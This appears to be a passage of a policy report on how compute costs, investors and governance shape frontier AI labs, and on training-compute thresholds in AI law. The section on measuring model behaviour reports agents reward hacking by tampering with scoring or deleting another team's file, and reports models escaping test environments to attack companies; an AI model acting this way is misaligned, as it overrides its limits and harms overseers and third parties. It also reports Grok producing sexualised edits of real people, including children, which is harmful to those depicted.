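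The size of the compute bill also depended on OpenAI's choice to compete at the frontier. Sutskever's July 2017 plan required OpenAI to "have the best AI results each year" and to secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". A laboratory that studied smaller models, or tested other companies' models, would have needed far less compute, but its researchers would have had less influence and no guarantee of access to the best models. The founders may have been right to compete, but once they decided to match Google, the amount they had to spend on compute depended on Google's budget.

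The cost also does not explain every concession to investors. OpenAI raised $13 billion from Microsoft while its cap on investors' profits was in force, though it is unknown whether it could have raised $122 billion that way. By 2025 OpenAI was competing for capital with companies that offered unlimited returns, and investors could ask for the same.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's first prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so its customers had covered nearly all of its costs so far. Much of the investors' money is a reserve that assures suppliers Anthropic can pay its rent for many years. A lab that financed itself from sales alone might have covered its current bills and still failed to get contracts with those suppliers.

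### What investors can and cannot control

Critics conclude that the compute barrier excludes any lab that won't promise investors a profit. This may lead to the pressure Mills (2026) describes in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, where labs with enormous valuations must keep improving their models to justify those valuations and must outpace rivals to earn back what they spend.

In Gan's race model, if investors' demands raised the commercial prize from half to three quarters of what three labs stand to gain, the cut in hazard needed to justify a month's delay would rise from 8.3% to 12%. If the labs' structure reduced the prize to a quarter, the required cut would fall to 4.5%. That is still eighteen times the figure under a common speed rule, so freedom from investors would not stop the labs from racing.

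Anthropic has tried to limit what its investors can demand. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company describes several protections:

- As a public benefit corporation, it must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose.
- A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees should have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board.
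- The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors.
- Strategic business partners mainly hold shares without votes.

Public shareholders therefore can't take over the board, but they can sell their shares, which makes future capital more expensive. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because of the company's public duties.

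The trust's independence is harder to judge. Its governing agreement isn't public, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). In early October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats was empty, so its appointees held three of six votes, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that its members have been chosen for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

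Protection from shareholders also raises concerns about concentrated power. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes the founders' votes as protection against outside pressure, but those votes also give seven people lasting influence over one of the most powerful AI companies. This is a milder version of the control that Sutskever and Brockman refused to give Musk.

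Compute suppliers have a firmer claim on a lab's money than shareholders do, because a compute contract contains no duty to balance profit against humanity's interests. If Anthropic spread its $682 billion of unconditional commitments evenly until 2045, it would owe about $36 billion a year, more than half its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Such payments affect some safety decisions more than others. A company that slowed its training could still sell its existing models and use the spare chips for safety research, but one that withdrew its main product would lose that revenue and still owe its suppliers.

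### Have investors changed safety decisions?

The best-known test of a mission-driven board came in November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The employees' threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire them and owned the computers they needed.

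This shows that legal control can fail when investors, staff and the main compute supplier all oppose it. It's weaker evidence about safety, because an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, and OpenAI's summary of the review ruled out concern about product safety as the cause. The foundation has much the same formal power today as the board had then.

In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His account fits the critics' argument well, because the team was competing with products for scarce compute. But a lab funded by philanthropy might have made the same choice if it had a popular product and too few chips.

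The main evidence about Anthropic comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling more dangerous models. The original version implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind, but let the company revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* traces how Anthropic loosened the policy in steps, each at a higher valuation. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones, and SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

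The link with valuation proves little, since Anthropic's valuation has kept rising and almost any revision would have coincided with an increase. The escape clause and the prospectus both suggest that the main pressure comes from rivals. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. It also tells them that it will lose to competitors unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

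However, Anthropic lost federal business because it refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such warnings are easy to make and protect a company from lawsuits, so the refusal is better evidence that a lab with commercial investors can still put a principle ahead of revenue.

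In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, which would bring extra safety rules into force. That would be a harder test, and outsiders would be able to see how a public company applies those rules when they delay a product.

### The race to the top

Amodei replies to the critics that a commercially successful lab can use competition to spread good practice, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Job candidates and customers prefer a company with a responsible reputation, so its rivals have to copy the practices that earned that reputation. When a candidate accepts an offer from Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

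He admits a tension in this strategy, because leading gives a company more influence over others but also speeds up the field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall.

Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, which can't settle whether Anthropic has made AI safer on balance. Anthropic also added a competitor, which greatly increases the danger in Gan's model. That model leaves out the benefit Amodei describes, because its labs are identical and can't improve one another's habits. But the benefit would have to be large to make up for the extra racing.

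The mechanism probably works best for practices that are visible and fairly easy to adopt, such as publishing a safety policy or admitting outside testers. A rival can copy one of these to please its recruits without falling behind. But a company that slows down alone gives up part of its lead, along with the influence and revenue that come with it. Amodei now wants legislation to set the pace for the whole industry.

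## xAI: what it takes to enter, and whether entrants are careful

Amodei's strategy depends on careful labs reaching the frontier. A high compute barrier doesn't ensure that they will, and the case for the barrier is much weaker if the companies that get over it are less careful than those it keeps out. Elon Musk's xAI is a good test because it started from nothing in March 2023, after Musk broke with OpenAI. That month, Musk also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

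### Less than two years to the frontier

xAI raised about $12 billion in 2024 and another $10 billion in July 2025, half of it debt. In January 2026 it raised $20 billion more. Sacra's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI* puts the total at about $42 billion. The investors in the last round included Nvidia and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, according to StorageNewsletter's *xAI Raises $20B Series E* (2026). The Qatari fund had also backed Anthropic four months earlier, so at least one large investor was willing to finance two labs with very different reputations for safety.

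xAI used the money to buy chips and installed them unusually fast. It says it turned an empty factory in Memphis into Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, in 122 days in 2024, and doubled the number of GPUs in another 92. If all the first 100,000 were H100s running at 40% utilisation, they could complete a 10^26-FLOP training run in about 29 days. Renting 100,000 H100s at the November 2026 price would cost about $2.7 billion a year.

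To avoid waiting for a larger grid connection, xAI powered the site partly with mobile gas turbines. It ran them without air-pollution permits, arguing that temporary units didn't need any. Local health officials approved 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the cluster started up. The case shows that a company can reach the frontier sooner by building before it settles whether it needs permits, though it is little evidence of how xAI tests its models.

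xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and it was competitive with the best models of the time. Grok 4 followed in July, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it first. xAI had reached the frontier in about 23 months and the top of that ranking in about 28.

Customers paid for very little of this. In 2025, xAI and X, the social network it bought that March, took in $3.2 billion and spent $12.7 billion on capital investment, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). Most of the revenue came from X. Sacra estimates that xAI's own AI products were bringing in about $500 million a year by December, or about $1 for every $25 of capital investment.

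Staying at the frontier has been harder for xAI than reaching it. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that after a wave of staff departures, Musk wrote in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". The company still releases new models, but by late 2026 they trailed those of the three leading labs.

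### Late safety documents

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. A safety framework sets out which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model acquires them. xAI published a draft on time, but it covered only future models. The company said it would finish the document within three months but published the final version after six, in August 2025.

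By then xAI had released two frontier models without a safety report. Developers usually publish one at launch, often called a system card or model card, so that outsiders can see which dangers they tested for and what they found. xAI published a card for Grok 4 six weeks after the launch. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing models without these reports. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but nobody outside the company could check the results.

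Other companies have also been late. Google took about three weeks to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI couldn't make that argument for Grok 4, which it advertised as the world's most intelligent model.

xAI's legal structure offers little protection against such choices. It began as a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, but dropped that status in 2024. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) states that Musk will control the outcome of shareholder votes, including the election of the board.

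### The Grok incidents

In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. The company promised to review such changes more strictly, publish its prompts and monitor Grok around the clock.

In July, after another change to its instructions, Grok posted antisemitic comments on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and removed the instructions, which it said had been active for 16 hours. xAI launched Grok 4 the day after the posts appeared.

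The most serious case began in late December 2025, when X users found that Grok would edit photos of real people, including children, to undress or sexualise them. In January Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations into X, and California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop producing such images. xAI first limited image editing on X to paying users, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

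The first two incidents look like failures to control changes to a live product. The third had more to do with what xAI chose to sell. SpaceX's prospectus describes Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as "more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings", according to *SpaceX Warns That Grok’s NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026). The prospectus also warns that the modes could produce exploitative images without the subject's consent.

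The financial penalty has been small so far. Particle News reports that SpaceX set aside about $530 million for probable losses in lawsuits, partly over such images. SpaceX spent $7.72 billion on AI infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, so the reserve equals about six days of that spending. Exclusion from a large market would hurt more, and Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters in April 2026 that SpaceX had warned investors it could happen.

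None of these incidents involved a model escaping control or helping someone build a weapon. But a company that can't reliably control who changes its model's instructions may also struggle to prevent someone from tampering with a more dangerous model.

### xAI's defence

Musk argues that the greater danger is an AI that its makers have trained to lie. In his view, a model that refuses awkward questions or repeats approved opinions is learning to deceive people, while one that seeks the truth and is curious about the universe will want humanity to survive. This would explain why xAI gives Grok fewer restrictions, but not why the company published safety tests late. Grok's "white genocide" replies show how easily someone inside xAI could make a supposedly truth-seeking model promote a political message.

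xAI has a better record on regulation. In August 2024 Musk supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures for the largest models, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In 2025 xAI signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though it rejected the other chapters. Meta refused to sign any of it.

### Grading the companies

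The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest comparison of developers. Musk was an early donor and signed the letter it organised in 2023, so it has no obvious motive to treat xAI harshly.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies, each in the areas they know, using evidence up to 3 June. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. A company's overall score is its average across the areas, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The table adds each company's founding year and compares its score with the one in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

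| Developer | Founded | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | Yes |
| Meta | 2004 | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | Yes |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) | No |
| xAI | 2023 | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | No |
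| DeepSeek | 2023 | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | No |
| Mistral | 2023 | not graded | 0.33 (F) | No |

The three companies that failed are the three youngest. They had very different amounts of money, so a lack of funds can't explain all three results. New companies may put off safety work while they catch up, or they may have had less time to write policies and build teams.

The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They found some useful threat analysis in its framework, but no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions, and no person or body with clear authority to make those decisions. A company could follow such a framework fully and still release a dangerous model.

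The index partly measures openness. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. xAI had answered for every earlier edition but not for this one. Two of its largest falls were in information sharing, from C to D, and in governance, from D to F. Some of its decline may reflect greater secrecy rather than worse safety work. The institute also can't verify what companies tell it, and the index leaves out important practices that they rarely disclose, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft.

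Established companies can also get poor grades. In the 2024 index, Meta received the only F, below xAI's D-, according to the United Nations University (UNU). In 2026 no company scored above a C+, and the reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

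### Measuring what the models do

A company can write good policies and still release a badly behaved model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched in December 2026, tests the models directly. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a shortcut to a good score instead of doing its job properly. The agent might tamper with the scoring program or cross a boundary it should respect. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes one case in which an agent that was supposed to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

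Gray Swan gave 20 models 25 scenarios, with five attempts at each variant, and averaged the share of runs in which the agent cheated:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

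Google, one of the oldest and richest companies in the field, has the worst score. It also made Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0% of runs, so two models from one company can differ more than typical models from two different companies. A single score for Grok 4.7 is therefore weak evidence about SpaceXAI's general habits, though it fits the poor marks for risk assessment.

With only 25 scenarios, small differences in score mean little. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal. The gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is far too large to be chance. But the ranking depends on which danger is tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to developers.

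A model with a low cheating rate can still be unsafe. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations during tests. A rare failure can do more damage in a more capable model, so the most careful developers could still present the greatest danger if their models are the most capable.

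### Does wealth select for care?

A cost barrier could favour careless companies if safety work slows companies down. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level. Suppose 100 careful teams choose a safety level of 0.8 and 100 careless ones choose 0.2, with each group's capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. If entry requires a score of at least 1, a careful team needs a capability of 1.8 and a careless one needs only 1.2, so 10 careful teams and 40 careless ones enter.

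The barrier in this example raises the share of developers who are careless from 50% to 80%, but it cuts the number of careless developers from 100 to 40, which leaves fewer chances of a reckless release. The share matters more than the number if the danger is that a few insiders will misuse their power, or that the winner of the race will be careless.

Care may also help a lab enter, as Amodei claims, by attracting staff and customers. Anthropic and xAI both reached the frontier with billions of dollars from investors, yet they rank at opposite ends of the American companies in the safety index. The barrier therefore admits both more and less careful companies, though two cases are too few to show which kind it favours.

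The companies that never got in are harder to judge, since a lab that can't afford a frontier model has no frontier safety record. Smaller developers are only a rough substitute, and the two measures give conflicting results for them. DeepSeek and Mistral scored below xAI in the index, but all four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated less often than Grok 4.7. Some of those four models, however, came from Nvidia, which has plenty of compute.

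A rule about conduct would have separated careful companies from careless ones more directly. For example, if developers had needed to publish a safety report before release, xAI would have had to hold Grok 4 back until its report was ready. That might have delayed the release by six weeks, or by much less if the company had started writing earlier. The cost of 200,000 chips gave xAI no reason to delay the release or start the report sooner.

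Scarce compute can even lead a careful lab to fund a careless one. Anthropic, which ranks first in the index, has agreed to pay SpaceX $15 billion a year for computing power until May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. That is more than SpaceX's AI business spent on capital investment in 2025. The deal takes chips away from Grok while it lasts, but it gives SpaceX the money to buy more.

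## Training-compute thresholds in law and the effect of efficiency gains

A law that makes developers publish safety reports has to define which developers it covers. Since 2023, most laws on frontier AI have done this with a training-compute threshold, which makes them depend on the compute barrier. A threshold picks out the right developers as long as the most dangerous models also take the most compute to train. It works less well as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

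### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators set thresholds on training compute to regulate the few models that might cause a catastrophe without burdening thousands of harmless ones. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, and an inspector can check the figure. A model's capabilities would be a more direct test, but nobody can measure them before the model exists, and developers sometimes miss a dangerous capability until after the model's public release.

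When progress came mainly from pretraining, regulators could also use compute to estimate roughly how capable the next model would be (Caputo, 2025). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

Thresholds also keep a law's scope narrow. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, supported them for this reason in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), but warned that any specific number risks becoming obsolete.

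### What the laws require

| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the federal government about training runs, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | Duties in force since August 2025 |
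| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
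| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, on California's model | Similar to California's, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

President Biden signed the executive order in October 2023. Its main threshold was about five times the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-4, so it was aimed at the next generation of models. The order also covered any cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second, which would take about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, roughly the size of xAI's first cluster in Memphis. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

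The European threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, but the provider can argue that its model doesn't. The European Commission can also apply this classification to a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many people use it.

California's law has two tiers of frontier developer. According to the National Law Review, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Smaller companies above the compute threshold mainly have to publish a basic report on each frontier model. The law concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but according to a California Assembly analysis, it sets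 no standard for managing them. A developer only has to explain whether and how it manages them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) observes that all three state laws concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

### How efficiency gains spread a capability

Any fixed threshold has to cope with the falling cost of training. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown built a simple model of this, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) set out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. It has two steps. A developer spends an amount i on compute, and the state of the hardware determines how many operations b that money buys:

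b = f_h(i)

The state of the algorithms then determines the performance p that the developer gets from those operations:

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Over time, a dollar buys more compute, and a given amount of compute achieves more. At November 2026 rental prices, $218 million buys about 10^26 FLOP. If the price per FLOP halved, the same money would buy 2 × 10^26. If better algorithms then halved the compute needed for any given result, that money would achieve what previously took 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

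Efficiency gains have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard set of photographs cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that everyone can get better performance for the same money, including the developers who were already ahead.

Together they explain why large investors tend to discover new capabilities first. Imagine a leader that spends $1 billion on training, a follower that spends $50 million and a research group that spends $1 million. A certain capability is still slightly out of the leader's reach. When efficiency improves a little, the leader gets the capability and the other two don't. If efficiency then improves sixfold a year and everyone benefits equally, the delay before another developer gets it is

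delay in years = log(leader's spending ÷ other developer's spending) ÷ log(6)

That is about 20 months for the follower and 46 months for the research group. By the time the follower arrives, the leader's $1 billion achieves what $20 billion would have achieved at the start.

Pilz and colleagues argue that the compute barrier delays the spread of a dangerous capability but does not prevent it. They therefore want governments to make large developers test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find, so that others can use the delay to prepare. They expect preparation to work better against cyberattacks than against biological threats, where even a better model may not find a cure for a disease that a weaker one helped create. They also warn that if the leading developers shelved a model they found uncontrollable, falling costs would still let someone else build it.

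### When the leaders lose their advantage

Large investors lose some of their lead where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better-funded developer has almost nothing left to gain. Everyone else catches up as the access effect continues. A ceiling could be dangerous if models became able to help someone cause a disaster before they reached it, because the leaders would have no better model to defend with, although they could still run more copies.

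Technical parity doesn't always bring commercial parity. A company that led early may keep its customers through winner-takes-all effects, such as the cost of switching away from a model built into the company's search engine or office software. Early profits may also let it expand until its costs are lower than anyone else's. In contests such as financial trading or lawsuits, a tiny performance advantage can be worth a great deal. When an early leader keeps its commercial advantage, dangerous capabilities spread while economic power stays concentrated, so society gets the problems that each side of the compute debate worries about.

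The basic model also assumes that all developers spend a constant amount and learn of improvements at the same time. In practice, the leading developers have increased their spending faster than others and kept their methods secret, both of which lengthen the delay before others catch up. OpenAI, for example, published the details of GPT-2's design in 2019 but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023. If a developer releases its model's parameters or has them stolen, the delay disappears.

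### How fast the requirement falls

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy had halved about every eight months since 2012. That is a nearly threefold efficiency gain per year, though their estimates ranged from just under twofold to more than fivefold. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and other colleagues put many different tests on a common scale and estimated a gain of about sixfold per year.

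In a post from the same month, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher argued that the rate may be far higher for matching an earlier model's capabilities. His figure may reflect more than better algorithms, because a developer that is catching up can learn from a stronger model's outputs.

Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today. The three rates give very different futures:

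| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after one year | After two years | Rent for that run after two years | Time until it needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $24 million | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $6 million | 15 months |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | $61,000 | 7 months |

The rents assume November 2026 prices throughout. Pilz and colleagues report that the computation per dollar from machine-learning chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the rents would halve about every two years. But H100 rents rose by nearly 60% in the year to November 2026, so newcomers can't count on compute getting cheaper every year.

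The compute needed for a capability now at the American state threshold would fall below the much stricter European threshold in about two years, even at the slowest of these rates. The follower's 20-month delay would lengthen to 33 months with threefold gains and shorten to 9 months with sixtyfold gains.

The last row is the least reliable, because an improvement that works in a huge training run may do little in a small one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) illustrates this with invented figures for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token. In these figures, the design saves almost no compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If many improvements are like this, the leaders gain more from them than small developers do. A sixtyfold gain between two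 large models therefore doesn't show that a hobbyist will soon be able to repeat the work for $61,000.

### Frontier models below the threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations, the American threshold. Some of the models below the threshold had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had been the main driver of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

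*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, says the total includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining, and quotes Anthropic as saying many models used "considerably less". Another user replied that the word "most" allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

If even one Claude model passed 10^26 operations, Anthropic is a frontier developer in California and has to publish a safety framework. But the law requires a transparency report only for a frontier model, so most of the year's Claude models may not have needed one. The law's definition of a critical incident also refers to frontier models. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but it may be doing so voluntarily for most of them, and the previous sections described how developers weakened voluntary commitments when competition increased.

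The gap is wider for a newcomer. A company that trained as efficiently as Anthropic could match some of the best models of 2026 without ever passing 10^26 operations, and so without becoming a frontier developer. California's law would then not require it to provide a framework, a report or notice of incidents, however rich it was. If it was slow to publish safety results, as xAI has been, it could legally publish none. A developer close to the threshold could also stop training at 9 × 10^25 operations and lose little performance.

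The disclosure also weakens one of the main arguments for compute thresholds, that outsiders can check them. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, and *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists the aims: a developer should know early whether the law covers it, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Training compute does well on the first two. But if informed outsiders overestimated the compute behind some of the world's most closely studied models, a regulator can't rely on public information to enforce the threshold.

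Even so, $218 million may not be enough to build a frontier model. It is about 4% of what Anthropic's short-term compute contracts cost in the third quarter, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The barrier seems to have moved from the final run to the experiments that make it so efficient, and a threshold on the final run doesn't count those experiments.

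### One number for two purposes

A threshold set at a fixed number of FLOP can't serve its purpose for long, whether it is meant to track the frontier or a level of danger. Legislators might want to track the frontier because new dangers will probably appear there first, in which case the threshold should rise as leading developers use more compute. A threshold meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger should instead fall as training becomes more efficient.

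In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that if training runs keep growing, between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26 FLOP. A regulator able to study a dozen models closely might have to review a hundred superficially. Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. They found that it would cover about 15 new models a year.

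A moving threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but it favours efficient developers. If one company trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would move to 10^26 FLOP and most of the 2026 Claude models would fall below it, even though a competitor's larger training run would not make them any less dangerous.

In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft federal safety bill that he said Anthropic had written and that treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he argued that the threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that compliance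 costs could give better-funded labs an advantage (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

Sacks is right that many companies can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $22 million in rented compute. But according to figures Kaplan published four days later, most of the 2026 Claude models used less than ten times the compute of the proposed threshold, and possibly less than the threshold itself. Anthropic could benefit from rules that burden start-ups, so its support for a low threshold deserves some suspicion. But it also had a good reason to avoid a threshold of 10^26, which would have exempted most of its recent models. A revenue test like California's would spare start-ups without raising the compute threshold.

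### What training compute leaves out

Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they make an exception for specialised biological tools. They estimate that the original AlphaFold was trained with only 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used. A similar tool that predicted how a virus interacts with its host could help someone design a weapon.

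Executive Order 14110 dealt with this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, but AlphaFold used a thousand times less compute than even that threshold. Regulators would do better to judge such models by their data and purpose, or to control the laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA that an attacker would also need.

The laws also don't count compute used after training, even though a model can often solve harder problems if it writes out a long chain of reasoning, makes many attempts and picks the best, or uses tools such as a web browser. The trillion-parameter model from the earlier example needs 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. If a user let it generate a billion tokens on one problem, it would perform 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost a few thousand dollars. That much compute is 0.002% of the American threshold.

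A model can be improved after its initial training with little extra compute. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), by Tom Davidson and three co-authors, examined techniques such as better prompts, tools and extra training on particular tasks. Most improved a model's results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. With a fivefold improvement, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^26. California's law counts the compute a developer uses for further training, but such training typically added less than 1% to the compute used in the original run. A customer may also add tools long after the developer has determined whether the law applies.

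Even with run-time improvements, regulators can still monitor compute use, because running thousands of copies of a model, each generating long chains of reasoning, takes a great deal of compute. The compute barrier may therefore still limit large-scale misuse after it stops limiting who can train a capable model, but a government would have to monitor how people use clusters as well as how developers train models.

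### A first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these limits. They see a threshold as a first filter, an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look, so it doesn't have to predict exactly how dangerous a model is. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer does some unnecessary testing. Defenders think developers should choose their precautions based on the test results rather than the amount of compute.

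Critics reply that the relationship between compute and risk is too loose and changes too quickly for a fixed number to be useful even as a filter. A filter can produce false alarms and still be useful if the next step imposes little burden, but not if it misses many dangerous models, because nobody examines the models it lets through. By that standard, Kaplan's disclosure counts more against the American threshold than Kumar and Manning's forecast does against the European one.

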